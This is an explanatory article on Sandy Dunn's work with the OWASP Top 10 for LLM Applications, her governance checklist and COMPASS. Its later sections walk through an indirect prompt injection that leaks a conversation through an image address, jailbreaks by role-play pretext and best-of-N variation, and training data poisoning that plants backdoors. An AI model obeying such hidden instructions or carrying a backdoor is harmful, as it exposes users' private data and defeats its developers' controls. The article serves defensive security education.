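# Sandy Dunn's role on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications core team

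## How the OWASP list began and how Dunn joined it

Sandy Dunn is a chief information security officer (CISO) and a volunteer on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of the main security risks in software built around large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Steve Wilson, a software executive, started the project in the spring of 2023. Dunn joined that year and became a member of its core team. Within the project, she is best known for a companion document, a cybersecurity and governance checklist for organisations that want to use LLMs.

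### What a Top 10 is for

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free resources on software security, and volunteers do much of the writing. OWASP modeled its LLM list on its older Top 10 list of web application risks. Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP, wrote the first edition of the web list, which Wilson dates to 2001 in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Most developers then had little idea how to build a secure website, and Williams wanted to explain the worst risks to them in accessible terms.

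An LLM application is a model plus the data, tools and other systems a developer has connected to it. Dunn gave an example in ITSPmagazine's podcast interview *OWASP LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist*. New York had put up a service that answered questions from small businesses, and one user asked it a business question, then asked for a poem about a wizard, and got both. This was fairly harmless, though Dunn pointed out that it spends somebody else's money. The example also shows why LLM applications need their own guidance. A developer can restrict a database to queries of a fixed form, but an LLM accepts any sentence a user types, so the developer can't list in advance all the ways of abusing it.

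In the project's code repository, OWASP describes the list as a "standard awareness document". The word "standard" is a little confusing, because the list is meant to raise awareness. It shows developers and security staff which problems to look at first, but it doesn't require them to fix those problems, and OWASP has no authority to make them. Dunn told ITSPmagazine that OWASP is "not a standards body", has no ties to a company or a country, and isn't trying to make anyone do anything. When people ask which formal standard they should follow, its volunteers point them to one.

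About a year later, Dunn said in a second podcast, ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, that the list had "really become a standard". Her evidence was that companies selling AI security products now explain how they defend against each item on the list, and that other people write guides to testing for those items. This is compatible with her earlier remark, because the list is a standard in the sense of a common reference that nobody has to comply with. A supplier that ignores it will still probably face questions from customers.

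According to *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future of AI Security*, an Infosecurity Magazine article on the first full version, Wilson wanted the list to become a foundation for regulators and standards bodies to build on. By then, the US Department of Health and Human Services had cited a preliminary version in a July 2023 advisory on AI and cybersecurity in the health sector.

### A draft made with ChatGPT

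When Wilson began looking into LLM security, there was plenty of research on AI security in general but very little organised work on language models. Wilson collected the existing papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarise them, then showed it a few entries from the web Top 10 and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in the same format. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Wilson put together this version 0.1 alone over one weekend.

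Wilson sent the result to Williams, who had written the original Top 10 and could judge whether a new one was worth having. Williams was also chief technology officer of Contrast Security, where Wilson was chief product officer. According to the O'Reilly chapter, Wilson didn't tell him that a machine had generated most of the list. Williams was encouraging, and the OWASP Foundation approved the project in May 2023.

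The draft made with ChatGPT served as a pitch for the project. Volunteers then spent a month brainstorming and wrote up their own candidate threats, so the published list's content came mainly from them, though some of the draft's ideas probably survived.

Wilson had expected 10 or 15 volunteers, but 260 people had signed up by the time ReversingLabs published *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*, an early report on the project. The group gave itself eight weeks, because Wilson reasoned that software teams had almost no guidance and that getting a first version out quickly mattered most. About a month in, when OWASP (2023) released version 0.5 as a preview, the project had more than 370 members and 100 active contributors.

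### From 43 threats to ten

The fullest account of the method comes from version 1.1, which OWASP (2023) published on 16 October 2023. By then the team had grown to nearly 500 experts, with over 125 active contributors, from AI companies, security firms, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. Team members had written up 43 distinct threats. Infosecurity Magazine reports over 45 proposals, but the two counts may differ only in how they treat overlapping ideas. The team cut the threats to ten through several rounds of voting. A sub-team then refined each entry, including its examples, attack scenarios and advice on prevention, and the project released the text for public review.

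Roughly a quarter of the members, then, were active. The others had signed up and perhaps read along, which is how Dunn started too.

Voting settled the list gradually. For version 0.9, the release candidate of summer 2023, OWASP (2023) merged two earlier entries and gave the free place to a risk that had narrowly missed the list in version 0.5. Each sub-team had at least 12 experts at this stage. The choice between the tenth risk and the eleventh was a matter of judgement, and the project changed it when reviewers objected.

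The team also used its judgement to order the ten entries. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that the team weighed how sophisticated a vulnerability was and how relevant it was to the way people use LLMs. Prompt injection, in which crafted input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, came first because every LLM application faces it, whatever the model. Insecure plugin design came seventh because it only arises if an application uses plugins, the add-ons that connect a model to other services. The ranking was based on systematically collected expert opinion, and the 2023 team had no large body of recorded incidents to check it against. The project did not use such data until the 2026 edition.

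### Dunn's route to the project

Dunn came to security through competitive intelligence, the study of rival products. HP hired her around 2001 to do this work on multifunction printers, and she thought a company selling such devices should care whether they were secure. As she tells it, most people at the time didn't want to discuss the subject. She taught herself from early security podcasts and by downloading tools such as Nessus, which scans computers for known weaknesses. She told ITSPmagazine it was amazing that HP hadn't fired her for some of what she did while learning. She later became CISO at Blue Cross of Idaho, a health insurer, and then took the top security job at a startup. By the time of that first interview, she was consulting and teaching at Boise State University.

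Dunn had gone numb to AI after years of vendors bringing it up in every sales meeting. When ChatGPT appeared, she waited about 30 days before trying it, then decided that she had never seen a technology move so fast. She started joining Slack and Discord channels to find out what the threats were and how to protect her own organisation. One of these was the Top 10 project's Slack channel. In the second interview, she said she was "kind of a lurker" there; she listened and sat in on a couple of meetings.

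Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that the Top 10 was for the software development community, the people building LLMs into products and connecting them to critical systems and data. A CISO, by contrast, has to decide what to allow when staff are already using chatbots and the business wants more of them. Dunn took Wilson an idea for a checklist that would help a CISO build a strategy. By her account, Wilson replied that it "sounds like a great idea. Let's create a sub project", and told her to go ahead.

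She then rewrote the document about five times because the field kept changing and other team members kept sending comments.

Wilson's answer was clever because it let the people voting on risks for the main list carry on, made the person with the idea responsible for the work, and left quality control to the other volunteers. Wilson shared responsibility elsewhere in the project too. Each risk had its own sub-team, and Wilson signed the version 1.1 introduction with Ads Dawson, who led both the release and the work on the vulnerability entries. Dunn gives Wilson "a ton of credit" for leading this way, and also praised Wilson for making sure that everyone had a voice without letting discussions turn into theoretical argument.

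All of this is Dunn's own account, told warmly and after the event, and the exact words may be slightly off because ITSPmagazine's transcripts are machine-made. The outline is easy to believe, though, because the project went on to grow this way. Dunn says the checklist led to further sub-projects, including guides to red teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would) and groups on threat intelligence and AI agents. By April 2025 the single list had become the OWASP GenAI Security Project, with over 600 contributing experts from more than 18 countries, according to IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond ‘Top 10’* (2025). It is unclear how much of that growth Dunn's checklist caused. With hundreds of volunteers and a subject this busy, other documents would surely have followed anyway, but the checklist does seem to have been an early example of how to add one.

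### What the credits establish

The credits list Dunn in version 1.1 but not in version 0.9, so her first credited involvement came between summer and mid-October 2023. She may still have joined "fairly early", as she says, because someone who only followed the discussions would have no reason to appear in the credits. In 2024, the project's wiki asked volunteers to add themselves to the contributors page, so OWASP relied at least partly on people to submit their own names.

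Version 1.1 prints the names of its core team members in blue, and Dunn's is probably one of them. This is an inference from the layout of the PDF, where most names run alphabetically in long blocks of text but 22, including Wilson, Dawson, Sotiropoulos and Dunn, sit apart in short alphabetical blocks. Version 0.9 has the same arrangement with 14 names set apart, close to the 15 core members that Infosecurity Magazine reported for version 1.0, so the short blocks probably list the core team. More directly, the guest biography for a 2024 SC Media podcast, *Inside the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, describes Dunn as a core team member of the Top 10 and of a second OWASP effort on AI privacy and security.

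Neither set of credits connects Dunn with a particular risk on the list. Both give names and affiliations but, apart from a few leadership titles, no tasks, so the same is true of nearly everyone else. The repository's front page credits Wilson with the first version and assigns no entries to anybody. OWASP's current Top 10 page lists a separate workstream for each of ten risks and names seven workstream leads, but Dunn is not among the leads. She may well have commented or voted on entries, as core members presumably did, but there is no basis for calling her the author of the prompt injection entry or any other, or for saying that she "wrote the OWASP Top 10."

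Dunn's part in the newest edition is less clear. The September 2026 announcement from OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of contributors and quotes Wilson, now a board member of the wider project, but doesn't mention Dunn. Cyber Security News names Wilson and Rock Lambros, a security consultant and former CISO, as the edition's project leads. Lambros told ITSPmagazine that he threw himself into OWASP's AI work, including the Top 10, after meeting Dunn at Black Hat, a large security conference. Dunn therefore contributed indirectly, because she helped bring in a future project lead.

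*Core Team Member*, OWASP's page of current profiles, lists eight people, including Lambros but not Dunn. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that Dunn has left the team.

Wilson is also missing from those eight. OWASP's training material lists Dunn as "CISO & COMPASS Lead". COMPASS is a later tool for planning defences against AI threats.

A second biography, SC Media's *Sandy Dunn*, must be later than the 2024 one, since it includes COMPASS. By then she was CISO at SPLX, a company that sells automated red teaming for AI systems. It describes her as a "core contributor" to the GenAI Project instead of a "core team member" of the Top 10, and as creator and project lead of both the checklist and COMPASS. The new label could reflect a smaller role in the Top 10, or only that the Top 10 had become one part of a bigger organisation. Speakers often supply their own biographies, so neither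 text is independent evidence of how much work she did. The second biography's account of the checklist is consistent with what Dunn had told ITSPmagazine about taking the idea to Wilson, and it does not claim that she wrote the list of risks.

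## The governance checklist and the tools that followed it

In 2023, Dunn kept meeting organisations at two extremes. Some were embracing chatbots fully, and she wanted to stop them from connecting one to their email and financial accounts when reports of prompt injection attacks were just starting to appear. Others planned to block chatbots altogether. She told ITSPmagazine that her answer to them was "you're probably not blocking it", because staff could turn to so many plugins and rival services. She also thought a ban would hurt the security team. Attackers were already using these tools to work faster, and she compared defenders without them to people with a pitchfork facing enemies with guns.

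Dunn wrote the checklist to help CISOs find a position between the two. She began work in August 2023, with Wilson's approval for a sub-project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Releases Security Checklist for Generative AI Deployment*. Dunn (2024), in *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist*, dates the first draft to 1 November 2023 and lists herself as its only author. The revision table credits the team alongside her from the public draft of 6 December onwards. A pre-release draft followed in mid-February (the table has February 2023, an obvious slip). Version 1.0, which credits 15 contributors including Dunn, Wilson and Sotiropoulos, came out on 19 February 2024. Infosecurity Magazine calls Dunn the lead author, which fits the revision table, where only her name appears in every row.

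OWASP's *LLM Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024) is dated 7 May 2024 and made small changes. Dunn and the team added a passage on Canadian regulation and credited three of the diagrams to her, but left the checklist's boxes unchanged.

### Choosing a strategy

The checklist items fill only about eight of the document's 32 pages. The opening pages define terms and describe threats. About ten pages at the end list free resources, mostly from OWASP and MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques. Dunn told ITSPmagazine that organisations should treat the arrival of AI as a chance to improve all of their security, which explains the long list of links.

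Some of the threats come from not using LLMs, because an organisation that avoids them may fall behind its competitors or look dated to its customers. The strategy section therefore treats adoption as a decision that needs planning, and includes a six-step diagram for that planning. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the preparation includes reviewing cyber resilience and security training, and talking to leaders about any plans to bring AI into their work.

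Dunn and the team write that, for many organisations, the most pressing threat that doesn't involve an attacker is "shadow AI". The term covers employees' use of unapproved AI tools and unsafe browser plugins, and third-party software that gains LLM features in an update. These updates are especially awkward because a company may have approved the software years earlier, and its approval process doesn't run again when the supplier adds a chatbot. Dunn gave ITSPmagazine the example of Workday, a personnel system that already brings AI into a company's environment, whatever the company's policy on chatbots.

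The document then describes five types of deployment, ranging from access to a public model, through licensed models, to custom models that an organisation trains on its own private data. A public service is convenient because an organisation can start using it almost immediately, but the provider receives whatever staff type into it. Training a custom model gives the organisation more control, since it can keep the data in-house, but it must then protect the whole training process.

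This choice affects which of the later boxes matter. A company that only uses a public chatbot can skip the box on securing a training pipeline, but should read the licence agreement closely. The boxes aren't labelled by type, so readers have to work out which ones apply.

### Threats, inventory and training

The checklist itself has 79 boxes in 13 areas. The first area, adversarial risk, covers competitors as well as attackers, and its first box is to scrutinise how competitors are investing in AI. This is an unusual start for a security checklist and may reflect Dunn's early career in competitive intelligence. The next box is about existing controls that AI has weakened. For example, voice cloning can now fool a help desk that resets passwords after recognising a caller's voice.

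Threat modelling means working out systematically how somebody could attack a system and which defences it needs. Dunn and the team recommend doing this before deployment because they consider it the most cost-effective way to reduce risk. The checklist's seven threat-modelling items are all questions, including whether the business can detect malicious input to its LLM, whether it can safeguard the connections between the LLM and existing databases, and how attackers might use generated content to deceive its customers.

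The asset inventory is the practical answer to shadow AI. An organisation catalogues its AI services and their owners, labels its data sources by sensitivity, and sets up a process for adopting new AI tools. It also adds AI components to its software bill of materials (SBOM), a full list of the components and dependencies in an application. Dunn described SBOMs to ITSPmagazine as nutrition labels for applications. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, the security team can use the SBOM to find every application that contains that component.

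The checklist's training items include teaching all users about copyright and licences, warning them about cloned voices and images, listening to employees' concerns, and being open about how the organisation uses AI. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist*, a practitioner's review, explains that this openness helps security because people who fear punishment will keep using unapproved tools and not mention it.

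### Business case, governance and law

Dunn told ITSPmagazine that the business case comes first. She compared putting an LLM into an unprepared organisation to throwing a stick of dynamite into a dysfunctional old bike factory and hoping it becomes more efficient. Sometimes the current way of working is the cheapest, and sometimes another kind of AI suits the problem better. But the business case is only the fifth area in the published checklist, and its six boxes are disappointing because they are examples of uses, such as "Better operational efficiency", rather than tasks anyone can complete.

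The governance items on the checklist are more concrete. One is to draw up a RACI chart, which records who is responsible for a piece of work, who is accountable for the result, who should be consulted and who should be informed. For an LLM application, the chart might list the development team as responsible for fixing a leak and an executive as accountable for it. Other items are to write an AI policy that builds on existing policies, and to publish a matrix showing which generative AI tools employees may use and for what.

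The checklist has 14 boxes on legal matters. They include checking who owns code that a chatbot helped to write, and reviewing insurance, because ordinary liability policies probably don't cover AI use fully. Another ten boxes, on regulation, deal mostly with hiring and monitoring employees. Under these, an organisation that screens job applicants with AI should ask the supplier how it trained the model and what corrections it has made to avoid discrimination.

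### Building, testing and red teaming

The area on using or implementing LLMs also has 14 boxes, and much of it would be familiar to any security team. It includes giving each user and program only the access it needs, checking the model's inputs and outputs, and requesting outside audits of suppliers. It also includes rehearsing an LLM incident in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through their response to an imagined emergency.

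Dunn and the team next recommend testing a model throughout its life, following the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A single round of testing isn't enough because an LLM can produce different outputs from the same input.

A model card is a standard description of a model's design, training data, performance and known limitations, while a risk card covers possible harms such as bias. The checklist includes reviewing both and keeping track of the cards for every model in use. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the organisation that made the model also writes the card, so a buyer is relying on the seller's own description.

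The section on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the weakest of the checklist's 13 areas. RAG fetches relevant documents and adds them to an LLM's input before it answers, and it is a common way to connect a model to an organisation's private files. The text explains why RAG is useful, but its two checklist items are links to outside articles, not security tasks.

The checklist's red teaming area has one item, which is to make red teaming a standard practice. An earlier item, in the inventory area, is to establish whether red teaming is required. The team probably meant the two for different stages, but a reader could fairly take them as conflicting advice. Resilient Cyber also warns that red teaming a supplier's system may break the supplier's rules or even the law, which the checklist doesn't mention.

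### An invented example: the insurer's chatbot

One rule in the governance area has large consequences for how people build LLM applications. A model should use only data that the least-privileged user of the system may see. To see what this means, take an invented health insurer that plans a RAG chatbot to answer questions from claims documents. It has four kinds of document and three groups of possible users, who may see the following:

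| Document | Claims assessors | Call-centre agents | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit guides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claim status and payments | Yes | Yes | Own only |
| Clinical notes | Yes | No | Own only |
| Fraud investigations | Yes | No | No |

If only assessors use the chatbot, it can draw on everything. Once call-centre agents use it too, the insurer has to remove the clinical notes and fraud files, even though the assessors are still allowed to read them. If members can use it as well, the insurer has to remove all the claims documents the chatbot was built for, leaving only the benefit guides, because no member may see another member's claims.

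The rule keeps clinical notes out of the model's input, so agents can't get them from the model. If the insurer instead loaded all the documents and instructed the model to withhold the notes, an agent could try to get the model to ignore that instruction, and no known defence against this works every time.

The insurer has two reasonable ways to rescue the product. It could build a separate chatbot for each group of staff, with its own documents, or use ordinary software to check each user's permissions and fetch only the documents that person may see. The permission check departs from a literal reading of the rule, which covers every user of the system, but it serves the same purpose and would also work for members. The check would not help if the insurer had trained the model on the claims, because the software can't reliably filter what a model has already learned.

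The rule also doesn't stop a chatbot from misreading a benefit guide and telling a member they have coverage that doesn't exist. The insurer needs testing and output checks for that.

### Dunn's four lessons

Dunn told Infosecurity Magazine that she wanted people to take four things from the checklist:

1. Generative AI is so different from earlier technology that protecting an organisation requires a completely different mindset.
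2. Attackers have the advantage, because there is so much to attack and it is so complex. The first thing to address is how fast they can use AI to speed up their work.
3. Organisations should approach AI holistically.
4. Existing law should inform their strategy. Few AI laws were enforceable at the time, but privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applied.

The first lesson is hard to reconcile with parts of the checklist. Dunn and the team write there that existing best practices are the best way to solve LLM security problems, including prompt injection. On the same pages, they acknowledge that an LLM can't strictly separate its instructions from the data it processes, so "solve" is too strong. The lesson and the checklist can both be partly right. The controls in the insurer example are old, and the new mindset is to assume that the model will sometimes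 fail and to limit what it can reveal when it does.

Dunn's first draft of the checklist covered more law, but the team found it too US-centric and kept the published version general. She told ITSPmagazine that she had started with US state privacy laws and begun adding India, China and Spain before recognising that the subject was bigger than LLMs. She thought it belonged with the OWASP AI Exchange, a related project that works on aligning AI security standards. The published checklist is still somewhat US-centric. It tells readers to check national rules, but its regulatory boxes name only US states, in two lists.

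### How well the checklist works

The checklist doesn't rank its 79 boxes or set a standard for ticking them. One company could tick the box for evaluating input validation after an afternoon's discussion, and another after six months of testing. Dunn argued for keeping the Top 10 to ten items because a list of 20, about a quarter of the checklist's length, makes her "want to hide under my desk", as she told ITSPmagazine.

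In the checklist's defence, Dunn and the team say that it is not exhaustive. They offer it as help with an initial strategy and tell organisations to extend it to suit their circumstances. Lambros made the related argument to ITSPmagazine that people new to AI don't know what they don't know, and that it is easier to start with something already on the whiteboard than with a blank one. This seems right. The checklist makes a good agenda for a first meeting between security staff, lawyers and managers, but completing it would be little evidence that an organisation is secure.

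Its statements about the law are more seriously out of date. In version 1.0, the team expected the EU AI Act to apply in 2025 at the earliest, and they still described it as a future law in version 1.1. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and its first prohibitions applied from February 2025, so the forecast was right, but anyone relying on the text today would think that none of the Act's duties applied yet. In version 1.1, Dunn and the team added a passage on Canada. They expected stronger requirements from the country's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

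Early reactions were favourable. Sotiropoulos told Infosecurity Magazine that the checklist was "a milestone", though he was one of its 15 contributors and so not a neutral judge. Resilient Cyber called it a concise and quick resource for identifying key threats and making sure basic controls are in place. These are opinions about the document's content. Finding out whether it prevents incidents would require comparing organisations that used it with similar ones that didn't.

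### From the checklist to COMPASS

In her second interview with ITSPmagazine, Dunn said she created the checklist using the OODA loop, which stands for observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, developed the loop to explain how a fighter pilot can win by going through these steps faster than the opponent. A CISO might observe which AI tools staff are using, work out what they mean for the business, decide what to allow and act on it, then repeat the process when the tools change. The loop doesn't appear in the checklist, and the checklist's areas don't follow the four steps in order, so it probably describes how Dunn approached the problem more than how to use the document.

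Dunn also said in that interview that she was planning to update the checklist. In mid-November 2026, OWASP's *AI Security Governance & Adoption Initiative* still listed version 1.1 as the newest, in English and Japanese, with version 1.0 in French. Dunn's later work went into separate tools, which address the checklist's lack of priorities more directly than a few new items would have.

One of these is the AI Threat Mind Map, which is linked in the notes to the second interview. Dunn had already drawn a diagram of AI threat types for the checklist. Seeing threats laid out together can help a team notice one it has missed, though the team still has to decide which to tackle first.

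For that decision, Dunn created what she called the AI red teaming compass, which analyses the threats and what each would do to the business. She described it to ITSPmagazine as a simple five-point system that starts from what an organisation knows, doesn't know and needs to know, then moves on to the next decision and how to help the business succeed. She compared it to raising children, where parents can't be scared of everything, so they refuse the motorcycle and provide a very large car with good bumpers and good insurance.

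The compass appears to have grown into the Threat Defense COMPASS, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project released in September 2025 with Dunn as its lead. OWASP provides it as a spreadsheet template with a runbook and a training video. Teams can use it to assess attackers who use AI, deployed products such as Microsoft Copilot, and projects their organisation is still considering. Dunn hasn't abandoned the older document; the notes to a later podcast, SC Media's *ATT&CK → ATLAS*, link to both.

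COMPASS is also based on the OODA loop, according to *OWASP GenAI Security*, a guide to the tool by the consultancy Elevate. A team scores each threat from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. The invented insurer might give a leak of clinical notes 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and a wrong answer about a benefit guide 2 for impact and 5 for likelihood. These scores are still guesses, and organisations can change the scale. But scoring requires a team to state which problem it considers worse and why, which it could tick all 79 boxes without doing.

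## Three central risks and Dunn's account of them

To score a threat in COMPASS, a team needs some idea of how the attack works. The first three entries on the 2023 list, prompt injection, insecure output handling and training data poisoning, are a good introduction to the rest. The OWASP team wrote those entries together. Dunn's own account of the risks comes from her two ITSPmagazine interviews, where she said far more about prompt injection than about the other two risks.

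### Prompt injection

An LLM application builds the model's input from the developer's system prompt, the user's text, and often documents or web pages. In a prompt injection, some of that text makes the model do what an attacker wants. In version 1.1, OWASP distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the text into the application, from indirect injection, where the attacker puts it in a website or file that the application later reads. Indirect injection is more worrying for ordinary users because the attacker needs no access to the application and the victim does nothing unusual.

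One of the scenarios in version 1.1 starts with a user asking an LLM to summarise a web page:

1. The attacker has already put instructions in the page. A human reader may not be able to see them, but the model can still read the text.
2. The application fetches the page and adds it to the model's input, next to the user's conversation.
3. The model follows the hidden instructions and includes an image in its summary. The image's web address contains a summary of the conversation.
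4. The application passes all this to the user's browser without checking it. The browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the private conversation inside it, to the attacker's server.

The user doesn't have to click on anything, and might notice only a broken picture.

The harm depends on what the application can access. The same sort of page can make a model with an email plugin delete the user's emails, or make one with a shopping plugin buy things. A job applicant can hide text in a CV so that the recruiter's LLM recommends them. In the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) added a case with no attacker. A company puts an instruction in a job description to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using an LLM to improve a CV.

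Version 1.1 recommends giving the model as little access as possible, asking the user to approve actions such as deleting email, marking outside content as untrusted, and treating the model itself as an untrusted user. It also recommends periodically checking inputs and outputs by hand, though OWASP says this only helps to find weaknesses.

Requiring approval wouldn't help the person summarising the web page, because nobody thinks of displaying a summary as an action that needs permission. Limiting access would help if the developer took it far enough, for example by having the application summarise the page in a fresh session without the earlier conversation. The model would then have nothing private to leak.

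### Why an LLM can't separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem, and developers found a good solution. Suppose a website looks up customers by name. If the developer pastes whatever the user types into a database query, an attacker can type query language instead of a name, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the query language SQL.

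A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The developer gives the database the query with a gap where the name belongs, and supplies the name separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats anything in the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command.

An LLM has no such gap, because the system prompt, the user's question and the web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens, or small chunks of text, from which it predicts the next token. Developers can label the web page as outside material and train the model to follow those labels. This makes attacks harder, but the training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

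Dunn used this comparison in her first interview with ITSPmagazine. She said an LLM is "not a database" where a developer can use parameterised queries and accept only certain input. In the transcript, she adds that "the code execution and the application are together", which is probably a slip or transcription error for code and data being together.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the same argument at more length in his December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks the comparison is dangerous because security staff who know SQL injection may assume that prompt injection has an equally good fix. Dunn avoids that mistake by noting that LLMs lack parameterised queries. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Respan, the 2026 entry on prompt injection also says that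 parameterised queries have no clean equivalent for LLMs.

Version 1.1 of the OWASP list attributed prompt injection to the mixing of instructions and external data, while the 2025 edition attributed it to the randomness in how models work. The earlier explanation is better. A developer can remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next token, but the model would still process the system prompt and a web page as one text.

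### Insecure output handling

The leak in the web page example required two failures. The model followed the wrong instructions, and then the application passed the model's output to other software without checking it. The second failure is called insecure output handling, which OWASP renamed improper output handling in 2025.

Anyone who can influence the model's input can influence its output, so if an application passes that output on unchecked, that person gains indirect access to the systems that receive it. An attacker may be able to run code in another user's browser if the application puts the output straight into a web page, or run commands on the company's server if it passes the output to a system's command line. OWASP keeps this risk separate from overreliance, its 2023 name for trusting an LLM's answers too much. For example, an accurate summary can still contain an image address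 that leaks the conversation.

The recommended defences are mostly ordinary web security. Developers should treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to other systems. They should also encode its output before a browser displays it, so the browser shows any code as plain characters instead of acting on it. This would have stopped the leak, because the browser would have shown some odd text instead of loading the image. A developer who wants pictures in summaries could allow images only from approved servers.

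These checks are more dependable than the defences against injection, because ordinary software can apply them the same way every time. However, they would not stop the hidden instructions from making the summary false.

In another, harder case from version 1.1, an application lets users query a database by chatting, and a user asks it to delete every table. The model writes the query and the application runs it. Parameterised queries don't help because they protect a command the developer has fixed in advance, and here the model writes the command. The developer could give the model a read-only database account or a set of prepared queries to choose from.

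The 2026 edition widened the entry. According to Respan, it now includes insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, creator of the security tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs (2026) that it also covers software that fetches links automatically when displaying text, which is how the browser leaked the conversation.

Dunn mentioned output handling only briefly, while going through the 2025 changes. In the same interview, Lambros said he would start with input and output validation if he were building an LLM application, though he had no hard data to support this.

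### Training data poisoning

A poisoning attack happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker gets false or malicious material into the training data, and the model reproduces it for people who have never seen the source. The material could enter during pre-training, when the model learns from large amounts of general text, or during fine-tuning, when a developer adapts the model to a narrower job using fewer examples. OWASP also lists embedding, the conversion of text into numbers that capture its meaning, as a stage where poisoning can happen.

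In the simplest case in version 1.1, a competitor publishes inaccurate documents, hoping that a model will train on them. An application that trains on its users' conversations is easier to attack, since attackers can type the false material in themselves. OWASP also points to two attacks on web data. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes a page after the people compiling a dataset have looked at it but before anyone downloads it for training. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, leaving editors no time to undo the change.

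The resulting model can be biased, give wrong answers, or contain a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. OWASP recommends checking and recording where training data came from, filtering out unusual material, preventing the model from collecting data from unintended sources, and testing the finished model for signs of tampering.

Filtering is difficult because an attacker may need very little material. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a model. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on over 20 times as much data. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data,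 which would make large models much harder to poison. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a more harmful backdoor or for the largest commercial models.

OWASP widened this entry to data and model poisoning in 2025. According to Respan, the 2026 edition covers any stage where a system takes in or reuses data, including the documents a RAG application retrieves. A false document is easier to deal with than a poisoned model, because a developer who finds the document can delete it, while the model usually has to be retrained to remove what it learned.

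Dunn didn't explain poisoning in either interview, but one of her general recommendations applies to it. She told ITSPmagazine that AI gives organisations a reason to find out where their data is, where it came from and "why you're trusting it". This is good advice for a company fine-tuning its own model, but a company that buys access to someone else's usually can't inspect the training data.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

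A jailbreak gets an LLM to do something its rules forbid. In her second interview, Dunn called prompt injection "an attack against the user" and a jailbreak "an attack against the system". Her example of injection was an attacker who gets into somebody's conversation with a model and asks for that person's sensitive information. Her example of a jailbreak was a user who gets forbidden instructions from a model by pretending they are for a theatre production.

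OWASP uses "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" differently. In version 1.1, the team treats jailbreaking as another name for direct prompt injection, in which a malicious user overrides or reveals the system prompt. In the 2025 edition, OWASP calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely, and notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. For 2026, Respan describes prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, a definition broad enough to include jailbreaks.

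Dunn therefore uses "prompt injection" to mean roughly what OWASP calls indirect injection. Her distinction between this and jailbreaking is helpful because it identifies the victim. The application's developer and the person summarising the web page both want to keep the attacker out. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so asking the user to approve an action is useless.

Her distinction works less well for some direct attacks. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker types instructions into a customer support chatbot to make it search private data and send emails. In Dunn's terms this is an attack on the system, but the attacker isn't necessarily trying to get past the model's safety rules, and the victims may be other customers. Most security people would call it prompt injection. Anyone comparing test results should check which definition the testers used, because a product that resists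 jailbreaks may still follow instructions hidden in a web page.

### What a passed test proves

Dunn said in her second interview that because an LLM's outputs vary, an attack might fail the first time and work on the third or fifth attempt. She said testers could trust a pass with older software, but now "a pass isn't necessarily a pass", because the tester may just not have triggered the failure that time.

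The arithmetic supports her. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 2% chance of working. A single test will miss the problem 98% of the time, and ten tests will all miss it about 82% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

A tester must work backwards from the results to the success rate. If 100 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be almost 3%, using the usual 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound. The table shows the bound for tests of other lengths, and the chance that an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts if the true rate equaled the bound.

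| Attempts in the test, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Attacker's chance within 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

A test needs to be much longer than the attack it is meant to rule out. Automated tools can run 10,000 attempts, but few people would run that many by hand.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. If an application either always resists a certain attack or always falls for it, repeating the attack 100 times gains the attacker nothing. But attackers can also learn from failures and change their approach, which can make later attempts more likely to work. Lambros mentioned Anthropic's research on "best-of-N" jailbreaking, which sends a model random variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. With up to 10,000 variations per request, this worked for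 89% of the requests tested on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

The figures in the table also apply only to the kinds of attack and the version of the application tested. Dunn pointed out that any change to the data or the model can allow a previously unsuccessful attack to work. A backdoor is even harder to find this way, because 10,000 tests can all come back clean if none of them includes the trigger.

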